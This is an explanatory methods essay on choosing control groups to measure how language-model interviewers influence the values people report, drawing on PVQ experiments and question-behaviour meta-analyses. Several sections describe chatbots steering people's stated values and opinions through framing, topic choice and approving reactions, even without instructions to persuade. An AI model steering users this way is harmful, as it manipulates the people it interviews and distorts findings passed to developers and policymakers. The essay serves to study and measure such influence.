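# Control conditions for measuring how a language model interviewer influences the values people report

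## What could change a person's answers when a language model asks about their values?

Researchers and companies now use language models to interview people. They give the model a topic and instructions, and it asks questions in ordinary language, basing each new question on the person's last reply. The resulting record of what the person cares about depends on the interview as well as on the person. To find out how much the interview contributed, researchers compare people whom a model interviewed with people who had something else, such as a fixed questionnaire, a human interviewer, a different model or no conversation at all. The choice of these comparison groups, called control conditions, determines which conclusions about the interviewer a study can support.

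Suppose a model asks a woman how she weighs her career against her family. She replies that her career comes first at the moment because she is up for a promotion. The model remarks that this sounds like an important step and asks what the promotion would make possible for her. She thinks about it and writes that the extra money would let her give up weekend work and see more of her daughter. The model asks whether time with her daughter is what matters most, and she says it probably is. The model records that family comes first and that career is a means to it, although she would have ticked "career" if she had answered the question on a form ten minutes earlier.

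The questioner is whoever or whatever asks about a person's values, whether a model, a human interviewer or a fixed form. Elicited values are the priorities recorded at the end of the questioning. Steering is a change in elicited values caused by what a particular questioner asks or says, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Where models conduct such interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer, and 80,508 people did. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports that many of them began with productivity at work, then mentioned other priorities when the interviewer asked what they hoped to gain from it. For example, a wish to automate e-mail became a wish for more time with family. Claude then classified each person under one main aspiration,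 and placed 11% under free time for relationships and leisure.

Anthropic treats the answer to the follow-up question as the person's real answer. That may be right, but the follow-up may also have prompted the new answer, because someone who has just said "productivity" can hardly repeat it when asked what productivity is for. The interviewer used the same list of questions with everyone, so there is no comparison group that went without the follow-up. Anthropic also acknowledges that asking about hopes before worries may have influenced the replies.

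Opinion researchers also use language models as interviewers. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, describe 422 interviews that a model held with French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and another 466 with Americans about what gives their lives meaning. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, discuss an AI voice interviewer that took members of a US opinion panel through a 123-question survey in about half an hour. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, had a chatbot interview 1,058 US adults about the economic impact of AI. Other systems are designed to infer a single user's values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred a person's values from casual conversations, and the researchers compared the result with the person's own questionnaire answers.

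Anthropic writes that its interview findings help shape how it builds Claude and that it shares them with policymakers. If the questions consistently pushed people toward certain answers, that bias would affect both Claude's development and what policymakers learn.

### Seven possible causes

The woman may have moved from "career" to "family" partly because she had already answered questions about her values. Answering questions on a subject can change later answers on it, whoever asks, so a paper form would produce some of this effect.

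Putting reasons into words can also change a person's answers. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, found that analysing reasons for holding particular values changed participants' values. In a second experiment, the change appeared only among participants who had not been given supporting arguments. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, set out to show that reasoning about a value has a stronger effect than being reminded of it. People who had contemplated their reasons for valuing equality later treated others more equally than a reminder alone would explain.

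A person's answers could also change because a conversation gives them more time to think. Discussing a question with a model can take several minutes, while ticking a box takes seconds. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) compared people who discussed a dilemma with a model and people who only read a fixed AI-written text about it. Those who discussed it spent 12.4 to 13.7 minutes on that stage, compared with 9.1 minutes for those who read, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra reflection.

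The model can also change a person's answers through the topics it raises and the words it chooses. By asking what the promotion would make possible, it brought home life into a conversation about work. Asking "what matters most" also invites a different reply from asking "what comes first this year". *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested framing on 336 people, each of whom discussed US defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one stayed neutral while the other two framed the facts to favour a smaller or a larger budget. Relative to the neutral chatbot, the framed ones moved people's preferences in the direction of the frame, although some people whose politics clashed with it held more firmly to their views. The chatbot that favoured cuts dwelt on moving the money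 to schools and health care, so the study does not fully separate the effect of wording from the effect of raising new topics.

The model also reacted, calling the promotion an important step. A person can learn from such approval which answers are well received. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people who talked to a model by voice shifted their opinions relative to a control group, even when the model had no instructions to persuade. The shift was stronger among those who had disagreed with the model at the start. The model's reactions could explain this, but so could several of the other causes, because the control group had no conversation with a model.

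Knowing that the interviewer is an AI may also change a person's answers. Tirumala and colleagues cite survey research suggesting that people are more forthcoming on sensitive subjects with automated systems than with human interviewers. They also cite a study in which chattier chatbots drew out more self-disclosure and slightly more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Some of the French voters in Geiecke and Jaravel's interviews preferred the AI because they found it non-judgmental. A mother who wouldn't tell a stranger that her career comes first might tell a machine, even though her values are the same in both cases.

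A model interviewer can steer people's answers through its choice of topics, its wording and its reactions. People may also answer differently because they believe an AI is listening, which can happen with any model interviewer they recognise as one, whatever it says. Answering questions, reasoning and taking time can also change people's answers, and these can happen with any questioner. They are not fully separate from steering, because an interviewer that keeps asking "why?" prompts reasoning that another would not.

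### Answers that people form on the spot

People often form a preference while answering a question about it, which psychologists call preference construction. An interviewer may therefore help create an answer rather than change an existing one. Maio and Olson's results fit this idea well. They describe values as truisms, beliefs that are widely shared and rarely questioned, so a person who has to justify one finds little ready support for it. Geiecke and Jaravel list helping respondents refine and clarify their own thoughts as a potential benefit of follow-up questions. In *AI and My Values*, the researchers asked participants whether gaps between the model's assessment and their self-report revealed a blind spot in their self-knowledge or a limitation of the AI.

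People already have values before they are asked about them. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments that tried to change values and described values as relatively stable but not immutable. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's broad ranking of values, which changes slowly over years, from the values active in a particular judgement, which change with the situation.

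The woman in the example may therefore have had no settled ranking of career and family for an interviewer to recover, in which case it makes little sense to ask how far the model moved her from it. Researchers can still ask whether a different questioner would have led to different recorded values for people like her, but this requires comparing groups on a common scale.

### Schwartz's values and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

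Many of these researchers use a scale that comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as beliefs about desirable ends or ways of behaving that hold across situations, guide how people choose and judge, and are ordered by importance, according to the summary in *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors*. He arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible motives side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The career side of the example falls largely under achievement, which *Human values, civic participation, and wellbeing* defines as personal success by social standards. The family side falls under benevolence, which is roughly concern for the wellbeing of people close to you and sits across the circle from achievement. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) presents short portraits of people, and respondents rate each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6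 ("very much like me"). One version has 21 portraits; the revised form, the PVQ-RR, has 57 and covers nineteen narrower values. Because some people give high ratings to everything, researchers subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores. For instance, the 121 people in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) rated self-direction at 4.86 on average and stimulation at 3.59, or 0.42 above and 0.85 below their own averages. The adjusted scores therefore show relative priority, so when one value's score rises, at least one other must fall.

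### Why before and after is not enough

The obvious study design is to give people the questionnaire before and after the model interviews them, then subtract the first scores from the second. The difference combines the effects of all seven causes with any change that would have happened without the interview.

The problem arises in an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who took 200 US adults through three stages. At each stage, participants read a real dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote advice for them and filled in a third of the PVQ-RR. One dilemma, similar to the woman's, was whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay in the current city, which the person's partner likes. The stages were the same for everyone except the middle one, in which 150 people talked for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and the other 50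 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers instructed the models to help people think and forbade them to recommend anything or advocate any values. The main outcome was personal focus, the weight people give to values such as achievement and self-direction over values such as benevolence and conformity.

Personal focus rose in all three groups that talked to a model, but it also rose slightly among the readers, who talked to nobody. Anyone who ran the study with only the ChatGPT group would have attributed that drift to ChatGPT too.

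A high correlation between the two measurements does not rule out such drift. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the control group's opinions before and after correlated at 0.94, but a correlation only shows that people kept their positions relative to one another. The correlation would have been the same if everybody had moved half a point in the same direction.

Randomly assigning participants to groups, or arms, makes the arms alike on average in everything that came before, including things nobody thought to measure. Drift, practice with the questionnaire and the day's news then affect all arms equally, apart from chance differences. Researchers look at the contrast, which is the difference in average outcome between two arms. Here the outcome is the change in a person's answers, so the contrast is the average change in one arm minus the average change in the other, and whatever affects both arms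 equally cancels out.

Random assignment can show that something in the treatment caused the contrast, but not which part. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the people who had a conversation also got several extra minutes, so either could have caused the contrast. Random assignment also keeps groups comparable only if everyone assigned is included in the analysis. Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people and analysed 336, leaving out those who lost the connection, did not finish the survey or made fewer than six exchanges with the chatbot. If people quit sooner when a chatbot annoyed them, the three remaining groups were no longer randomly formed.

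### How large an effect is, and how sure anyone can be of it

Right after the conversation, participants in Rahman and colleagues' ChatGPT arm had moved an average of 0.429 points further toward personal focus than the readers. At the first stage, the standard deviation between people, roughly the typical distance of one person from the average, was 0.837 points. Dividing the 0.429-point difference by this standard deviation gives a standardised effect (d) of 0.51, which measures the difference relative to how much people already varied. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle of the group to about its 70th percentile.

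A different fifty people per arm would have produced a somewhat different estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. For ChatGPT, the interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 0.17 to 0.69 points, or from d = 0.2 to d = 0.8. Zero is well outside this range, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be small or large.

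The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It matters most when a study detects no effect. Rahman and colleagues could not distinguish the effects of their three models. The widest gap between two models was 0.117 points right after the conversation and 0.145 points one task later, but the minimum detectable effect for such a gap was 0.372 points. If one model really moved people's answers 0.2 points further than another, a study of this size would miss the difference about two times in three. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes roughly four times as many participants.

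## What does each comparison group subtract?

Comparing the model interview group with another group subtracts the effects of whatever both groups did, so the choice of comparison group determines which effects remain in the difference. For example, the difference includes the effect of answering questions about career and family if the comparison group went straight to the final questionnaire, but not if that group answered such questions too.

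Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. He writes $Y_t(u)$ for the response that person $u$ would give after a treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ for the response the same person would give after a control $c$. The effect of $t$ on $u$, relative to $c$, is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. Nobody can observe both responses for the same person. The woman who weighed her promotion against her family talked to the model, so we can't observe the answer she would have given after filling in a form instead. Having her fill in the form afterwards wouldn't reveal it, because she would already have had the conversation. Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect, $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, where $E$ is the average over a population. We can estimate the first term from one randomly assigned group and the second from another.

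The control is part of this definition, so changing the control changes the quantity being measured. In treatment research, the difference can be large. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis, estimates the benefit of group treatment at 0.89 standard deviations against waiting lists and minimal attention, 0.28 against usual care, and −0.12 against active controls, which give the comparison group something substantial to do. The last two estimates are statistically compatible with no benefit. Trials with different controls may also differ in other ways, but any estimate of how well group treatment works still has to specify the comparison.

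### Seven arms

The table orders the arms by how much they share with a model interview, from least to most. Everyone answers the same value questions at the end, so any effect of the questions themselves cancels in every row. The right-hand column lists what remains after subtracting the arm's average from the average of the people the model interviewed.

| Comparison arm | What it shares with the model interview | What remains in the difference |
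|---|---|---|
| No-dialogue baseline: people go straight to the final value questions | The final questions, the date, the kind of participants | Everything the interview adds: answering questions, giving reasons, taking time, the model's topics, wording and reactions, and the belief that an AI is listening |
| Unrelated conversation: people chat with a model about, say, cooking | Chatting with a model, the time it takes, the belief that an AI is listening | Answering and reasoning about values, and any topics, wording and reactions that bear on them |
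| Text to read: people read a fixed passage on the subject | The subject, and whichever considerations the passage contains | Answering, giving reasons, further considerations that the model raises, its reactions, any extra time |
| Scripted questionnaire: everyone gets the same prewritten questions and no reaction | Answering questions about values, and giving reasons if the script asks for them | Topics and wording that depart from the script, follow-ups that fit the person's replies, reactions, the belief that an AI is asking, any extra time |
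| Replayed questions (a yoked control): people get, as fixed text, the questions a model composed for someone else | Answering questions about values, in a model's own choice of topics and words | The fit between each question and this person's replies, reactions, and the belief that an AI is listening, if the form does not create it too |
| Human interviewer | A live conversation about values, with follow-ups and reactions | The belief that an AI rather than a person is listening, and every difference in what the two ask and say |
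| Another model | A live conversation about values with an AI | Differences between the two models in topics, wording, reactions and length |

The order is only approximate. An unrelated conversation involves chatting with a model about a different subject, while a text to read covers the same subject as the interview without a chat. These two arms differ in both respects, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to either one alone. A scripted questionnaire, however, only adds questions to the no-dialogue baseline, so subtracting the baseline result gives the effect of answering those questions.

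Researchers have already used several of these arms. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used unrelated conversations as the control in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared four arms, ranging from no questioning to a chatbot that reacts. The neutral chatbot in the defence-spending experiment by Wise and colleagues is a variant of the last row, because the experiment gave one model different instructions instead of using two models.

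What a comparison arm shares with the interview also depends on how researchers build it. The text in Rahman and colleagues' reading arm restated only considerations already in the dilemma, so the difference between the arms still included the effect of any new considerations a model raised in conversation. Adding the considerations that models usually raise to the text would have removed some of that effect. Similarly, when a script appears on a plain web form, the difference still includes the effect of believing that an AI is listening. Presenting the same script in a chat window labeled "AI assistant" removes most of that effect.

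Time is harder to equalise. *Control Group Design*, a guide for research on mind-body therapies for depression, recommends that an active control match the treatment in contact time and attention from staff, so that neither can explain a difference. If a model interview takes twelve minutes and the form takes four, the difference between the groups includes the effect of eight extra minutes of thought. A researcher could lengthen the form, but more questions about career and family would make people think harder about both, and questions about holidays might remind them of free time.

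The cleanest comparison would change only one feature. *Describing what the body plays*, a reporting checklist for studies of body percussion, lists a "dismantling control", which is the same intervention minus one component. For an interview, this could be model A with an instruction never to comment on an answer. Comparing it with model A without that instruction would show the effect of the comments, provided the instruction did not also change the questions. Researchers would have to check the transcripts for such changes.

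### An invented example

Suppose a final question asks people to rate themselves from 1 (career matters far more to me) to 7 (family matters far more to me). The following averages are invented, and the groups are so large that we can ignore chance differences. People average 4.00 if they go straight to the final question, 4.10 if they first complete a scripted questionnaire, 4.22 if model B interviews them first, and 4.30 if model A interviews them first.

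Model A's average is 0.30 above the no-dialogue baseline, and the arms in between split that figure into three parts:

$$0.30 = \underbrace{(4.10 - 4.00)}_{0.10} + \underbrace{(4.22 - 4.10)}_{0.12} + \underbrace{(4.30 - 4.22)}_{0.08}$$

The 0.10 difference supports the claim that completing this script moves people toward family, compared with answering the final question without it. It estimates the effect of being asked, which is the change that comes simply from answering questions on a subject. The estimate also depends on the script's wording and topics. A script with more questions about ambition might have produced 0.03 or even moved people toward career.

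The 0.12 difference supports the claim that an interview with model B moves people further toward family than this script does. Model A moved people at least as far, so 0.12 is also the part of the shift beyond the script that both models produced. That part is a candidate for shared steering, meaning a shift that several models produce alike. Some of it may instead come from the extra minutes of thought or from the belief that an AI is listening, neither of which depends on what the models asked. Two models are also weak evidence that the steering is shared. A third model with an average of 4.12 would cut the common part to 0.02.

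The 0.08 difference supports the claim that model A moves people further toward family than model B does. This is model-specific steering, the part of a model's influence that differs from other models'. People in both arms answered questions and knew they were talking to an AI, so neither fact can explain the difference, but the extra time could if model A's interviews also ran longer. The figure doesn't show which model is at fault, if either is. Model A may push people toward family, or model B may keep them from moving toward it.

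The full 0.30 is the right number for someone choosing between interviews with model A and no interviews at all. An organisation that already uses the script and is considering replacing it with model A needs 0.20, the sum of 0.12 and 0.08. The statement "Model A shifts people's values by 0.30" is true relative to no conversation, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a warning about AI, because a form also produces a third of that shift.

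If a study also had an arm of human interviewers, and that arm averaged 4.15, model A's average would be 0.15 higher. A polling firm that replaced these interviewers with model A should expect its average to rise by that amount. The difference does not measure how much model A steers people beyond the effects of ordinary conversation, because human interviewers steer too, and people may answer differently when a stranger is listening. For example, the wish to look like a good parent might add 0.10 to what people tell a human and nothing to what they tell a machine. Without that pressure, the human arm would have averaged 4.05, and the gap due to what the two interviewers asked and said would be 0.25. If the human interviewers had averaged 4.30, the difference would have been zero even though model A moved people 0.30 from the baseline.

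### Why the parts are not separate causes

The three parts add up to 0.30 whatever the arms contain, because the averages for the script and model B are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. This would hold even for an unrelated arm. If people who listened to a weather forecast averaged 3.70, the same 0.30 would split into −0.30 and 0.60. The parts add up by arithmetic alone, so their sum is no evidence that three causes acted one after another.

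The parts might not describe any single person either. Suppose half the participants have young children. The script moves these parents 0.20 toward family and doesn't move anyone else, so the average is 0.10. Model B's interview also moves the parents 0.20, but it moves everyone else 0.24, so the average is 0.22. Nobody moved 0.10 because of the questions and another 0.12 because of the model. Averages can also hide people who moved in opposite directions, as in Wise and colleagues' study, where some participants hardened against the chatbot's framing.

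Causes can also interact, so the effect of one depends on whether another is present. For example, if the question is what the promotion would make possible, the woman might write "more money" on a form and move on. If a model is going to reply, she may write a paragraph and discover as she writes that she wants her weekends back. Having a questioner who will respond changes how much thought the same question provokes.

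In another invented arm, people who chat with model A about cooking average 4.00, the same as the baseline. A reactive questioner therefore adds nothing when the conversation is about cooking, but adds 0.20 (4.30 minus 4.10) when people are answering questions about career and family. Those questions add 0.10 on a form and 0.30 in a conversation with model A. The 0.30 shift cannot be divided uniquely between the questions and the questioner, because 0.20 of it appears only when both are present. A researcher who attributes that 0.20 to the questioner is relying on having subtracted the script's effect first.

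*Effectiveness of psychotherapeutic, pharmacological, and combined treatments for chronic depression*, a systematic review, uses "incremental" for what a component adds in trials that compare a single treatment with a combined one. The 0.12 and the 0.08 are incremental in the same sense, since each is what one arm adds to another. To find out whether two components interact, researchers have to vary both. A heading in the textbook *Causal Inference* reads "Interaction requires a joint intervention." Interviews don't allow every combination, because a model cannot react to an answer about values that nobody has given. Chatting about cooking is the nearest substitute, but praise for a recipe may work quite differently from praise for a career.

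### Why a claim of steering must name its reference

The argument for naming a reference has two premises, the first of which is that steering exists only relative to some other questioner. Steering is an effect of what a questioner asks or says, and Holland defines an effect as the difference between what happens under one cause and what would have happened under another. In the invented example, model A steers people toward family by 0.20 relative to the script. Relative to a model C with an average of 4.40, the same interviews steer people toward career by 0.10, even though model A has not changed.

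People in the no-dialogue baseline are not interviewed, but they still answer the final questionnaire, which has its own fixed topics and wording. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, notes that methods of asking that ought to be equivalent often produce systematically different responses. If that holds for questions about career and family, removing the interview does not remove the questionnaire's influence on the answers.

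The second premise is that no questioner is neutral by nature. Anyone who asks about values has to choose which topics to raise first and how to word them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position, and that declining to take a position implicitly favours the stronger side. Similarly, if an interviewer never mentions home life to a woman who arrives thinking about her promotion, her answers will tend to stay with the promotion.

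Rahman and colleagues instructed their models to be even-handed, but the reported values of people who talked to the models still shifted relative to those of people who read the text. By the argument's own standard, this shows that the instruction failed to make a conversation equivalent to the text, but not that the text was neutral.

If both premises hold, "model A steered people toward family" is incomplete without a comparison, such as "model A moved people 0.20 further toward family than this script did." The second claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of the script, so steering is still a matter of fact. But researchers often measure a shift against whichever comparison group was convenient and then report it as a property of the model, which the premises rule out.

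### Is a script by opposing sides neutral enough?

Someone could accept this in theory but still object that it is pedantic when the script is good. Suppose career coaches and campaigners for shorter working hours write the script together, and each side strikes out any question it thinks favours the other. Neither side can complain about the script, so it seems fair to call a shift away from the answers it produces "steering" without qualification.

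Joint authorship helps, but not enough to support the objection. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and held that neutrality of effect was impossible. His example was education, which inevitably influences the social climate. The coaches and campaigners have a fair procedure and perhaps an even-handed aim, but their script could still be the one that moved people 0.10 toward family, for instance because any question about how people spend their time reminds them of home. They couldn't discover this by rereading their questions and would have to compare the script with another arm, which would itself be a reference.

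The two sides also agree on what the dispute is about. A script about career and family gives little room to someone who puts religion or friendship first, and neither side has a reason to notice. The script can be fair to both sides and still lead everyone to rank a third value lower.

Fisher and colleagues hold that full neutrality is out of reach but, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree. That seems right for scripts. When opponents write a script together, they will catch loaded wording that allies would miss, and people on either side have some reason to trust a comparison with a text that both approved. A jointly written script is therefore a better reference than a script from one side alone. It is still not fully neutral, and a report can name it as the reference without losing anything.

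Researchers can measure how much the choice of script matters. Suppose three pairs of opponents each write a script, and the three averages are 4.06, 4.10 and 4.13. Model A's lead is then between 0.17 and 0.24, and "model A steers toward family" is harmless shorthand. If the third script had averaged 4.33 instead, model A would be ahead of two scripts and behind one, and the shorthand would hide the disagreement between scripts. *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (Porter and Velez, 2021) recommends a similar approach for placebo texts, the irrelevant passages that control groups read. It advises researchers to average over many placebos when they don't know exactly which side effects a placebo adjusts for, and Porter and Velez used the language model GPT-2 to generate 5,000 of them. Such an average depends less on any one author's choices, but it still reflects its source, here a model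 trained on internet news pages. Researchers who average over scripts would therefore need to report who wrote them.

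## How much do answers move without any relevant conversation?

People in a no-dialogue baseline answer the final value questions without having a conversation first, but in many studies they have already answered the same questions once because researchers wanted an initial measurement. If answering the first time changes their later answers, the baseline shifts even without a conversation. Psychologists have studied how much questions alone can change people, but they have mostly measured later behavior rather than values.

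### The question-behaviour effect

The question-behaviour effect is the change in people's behaviour caused by asking them about it. In one experiment, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) cites that experiment and pools 116 published tests in which people stated an intention or predicted their own behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.24, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about its 59th percentile.

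Rodrigues, O'Brien and French (2015), in *The question-behavior effect*, pooled 33 randomised comparisons between people who answered questions about their health behaviour and people who did not. They found a much smaller effect of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.13.

The two reviews had different inclusion criteria. Wood and colleagues covered shopping and blood donation as well as health, but accepted only published studies that used one of the established names for the effect. Researchers who set out to show a named effect may be more likely to publish when they find it. Rodrigues and colleagues covered only health, but accepted studies using any kind of question, including questions about past behaviour. In a 2016 commentary with the same title as the larger review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta compared the two and concluded that the case for using the effect in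 public health was limited.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Results from small studies vary widely, so a complete collection should include small studies that found little or no effect as well as some that found large ones. Rodrigues and colleagues found too few with weak results, and a formal test suggested this was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). Some of the studies had also added other persuasive techniques to the questionnaire. Only one of the 41 studies was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to an analysis before seeing the results.

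*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) added ten newer studies, several of them large and preregistered, and the overall effect fell to 0.06.

| Studies in the 2020 review | Number of studies | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Preregistered | 6 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Not preregistered | 37 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
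| Questions on a form | 36 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Questions in an interview | 7 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Student participants | 17 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Other participants | 26 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

The preregistered studies, which account for more than half of the roughly 104,000 participants, found no effect. They also asked in a different way from the other studies, so selective publication may not explain the difference in results. The largest posted a questionnaire to nearly 20,000 people in the UK before inviting them to bowel cancer screening. Some people never fill in a posted form but still count as "asked" in the analysis, which dilutes any effect on those who did. Analysing only the people who returned the form would not solve the problem, because they may also be more likely to attend screening anyway. In a study of a model interviewer, nearly everyone who reaches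 the end has answered the questions, so the dilution would be smaller.

The effect also varied a good deal between behaviours. It was 0.50 for flossing (based on a few small studies) and 0.21 for physical activity, but 0.03 for drinking and slightly negative for sexual behaviour. The average of 0.06 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular topic.

These figures are small compared with the difference of 0.51 between the ChatGPT group and the readers in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where both groups filled in the same questionnaires. If asking people questions changes their values about as much as it changes their behaviour, asking alone is too weak to produce a difference that large. But it could easily account for an effect of 0.05 in a study that compares people who were interviewed with people who were not asked anything.

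### Why a question might change anything

One explanation is that a question makes an existing attitude more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind faster. A woman who has just answered several questions about her daughter will think of family more readily when she fills in the final questionnaire. Her answer can change even if her attitude to family has not.

Another explanation is that people want to be consistent. Saying how they will behave makes them aware of what they ought to do and how often they have failed to do it. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance, and people can reduce it by doing what they said they would. On a value questionnaire, they can be consistent more easily, by repeating their earlier answer. Someone who has told an interviewer that family comes first would feel inconsistent if she ticked "career" two minutes later.

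A question can also motivate people by giving them information about themselves. Rodrigues and colleagues give the example of a person who fills in a form about alcohol, realises from the total how much he drinks, and cuts down. A form that asks how many evenings the woman spent with her daughter last month could similarly affect her priorities.

Wood and colleagues describe another group of explanations, in which people imagine an action when they predict it. The action comes to mind more easily later, and they may mistake that ease for an inclination to act.

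Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations, but their tests were indirect. Few studies had measured how fast attitudes came to mind, so the reviewers rated how favourable each group's attitude was likely to be and multiplied the rating by the share of people who had answered the questions. For dissonance, they rated how uncomfortable a participant would probably feel after acting inconsistently. By relying on ratings like these, they could have missed a real mechanism. Experiments on dissonance have had mixed results. In one, an exercise known to reduce dissonance weakened the effect of the questions, but in another, people with a strong preference for consistency responded no differently from anyone else.

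The explanations matter for a study of values because they predict different errors. If consistency dominates, people will stick to their first answers, and an early questionnaire will make later steering look weaker than it is. Accessibility could instead make people's answers diverge. Wood and colleagues report that questions sometimes reduced a behaviour among people who disliked it. Similarly, questions about career and family might move career-minded people toward career and family-minded people toward family without changing the average, so a researcher who compared only averages would miss the effect.

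### From behaviour to values

Neither of the two health reviews shows how far questions move attitudes or values, because both excluded studies that measured only intentions or people's confidence in their own ability. The closest direct evidence comes from *Why does asking questions change health behaviours?* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment with 151 university staff and students. After reporting their intentions to eat healthy food, participants had more accessible attitudes toward it than people in two control groups, as measured by response speed. This shows that asking about intentions brings an attitude to mind, but not that it makes the attitude more or less favourable.

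Maio and Olson's experiments measured values and found that they changed, but the participants analysed their reasons for holding those values, which involves considerably more than rating a portrait from 1 to 6. An interview in which a model keeps asking "why?" is more like analysing reasons than filling in a questionnaire.

The effect on values could be larger than 0.06 because the final questions come minutes after the first ones, whereas many of the behaviours in the reviews took place weeks or months later. It could also be smaller, because values are broad and relatively stable, and people have usually had more practice at ranking family and career than at planning to floss. Because there is so little direct evidence, a researcher who needs the number for a particular questionnaire has to measure it by asking only some participants the questions beforehand.

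### How a pretest changes the result

A pretest measures the outcome before the conversation. It can affect a study in two ways, and random assignment deals with only one of them. If the pretest moves interviewed and non-interviewed participants alike by 0.03 points toward family, that shift cancels out when the two groups are compared.

The pretest can also change how people respond to the interview. Filling in a value questionnaire may start the woman thinking about her weekends, so that she has already begun to form an answer when the model asks what the promotion would make possible. Psychologists call this pretest sensitisation. Rodrigues and colleagues describe the corresponding problem in health trials, where an initial questionnaire can make people think about their behaviour and engage more with the treatment. The comparison group has no interview, so comparing the two groups does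 not remove this extra response.

Initial questions can also make a trial underestimate a programme's effect on people who were never questioned. If the questions alone make heavy drinkers cut down, for example, a programme against drinking has less left to achieve. A pretest of values would also lead to an underestimate if people remembered their answers and wanted to stand by them.

The Solomon four-group design can detect both problems. Researchers randomly assign people to take a pretest or not, and to have the interview or not, which makes four groups. Everyone answers the final questions. The table uses the invented scale from career (1) to family (7). The bottom row repeats the earlier averages for model A and for people who went straight to the final question, and the top row is new.

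| | Interview | No interview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | $Y_{PI}$ = 4.45 | $Y_P$ = 4.03 | 0.42 |
| No pretest | $Y_I$ = 4.30 | $Y_0$ = 4.00 | 0.30 |

The effect of the pretest on people who have no interview is $Y_P - Y_0$, or 0.03. The interaction is the amount by which the pretest changes the effect of the interview:

$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{PI} - Y_P) - (Y_I - Y_0) = 0.42 - 0.30 = 0.12$$

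A study with only the top row would find that the interview moves people's answers by 0.42 points, which is correct for people who have just filled in a value questionnaire. A company whose model interviews customers with no questionnaire beforehand should expect 0.30. If the pretest had made people stick to their first answers, $Y_{PI}$ might have been 4.18, giving an interaction of −0.15.

The design needs a large sample. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so with equal groups its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is about 1.4 times that of either difference alone. In the groups without a pretest, researchers also cannot subtract each person's starting answer, which is the main benefit of a pretest. This loss can be serious, as the first of the two experiments below shows.

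### A control group that talked to a recorder

*The AI's Poker Face* tested whether a model shifts opinions when nobody has told it to persuade. The 616 UK participants rated feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then talked by voice to GPT-4o for about ten minutes on average. In the non-directive group, the model was told only that the person wanted to discuss the question and that it should keep its replies short and the conversation going. In the other two groups, it also had to maintain a position, and the two positions were on opposite sides. The control group had no contact with a model and recorded a short spoken account of their views. Everyone then answered the question again.

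People in the non-directive group moved an average of 0.54 points toward "not far enough". The control group, who never spoke to a model, moved 0.22 points in the same direction, about two fifths as far. The 95% interval for the control group, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.08 to 0.36.

The control group's drift has several possible causes. Its members had already answered the question and put their views into words, and they knew that researchers could listen to the recording. The second question also asked them to reconsider in light of the "conversation/reflection exercise", which practically invites a revision. No group answered twice with nothing in between, so the experiment cannot show how much each cause contributed. Dividing 0.22 by the initial spread of opinions gives a standardised drift of 0.08. This is close to the estimates for the question-behaviour effect,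 but probably by coincidence, because the drift combines all of these causes and concerns an opinion rather than a behaviour.

The control group showed little sign that speaking aloud drove people further toward the side they already favoured. A person who started one point higher than another ended 1.02 points higher on average, so the gaps between people barely changed. The whole group shifted slightly in one direction, which social pressure could explain, because support for women's equality is a respectable view to express on a recording.

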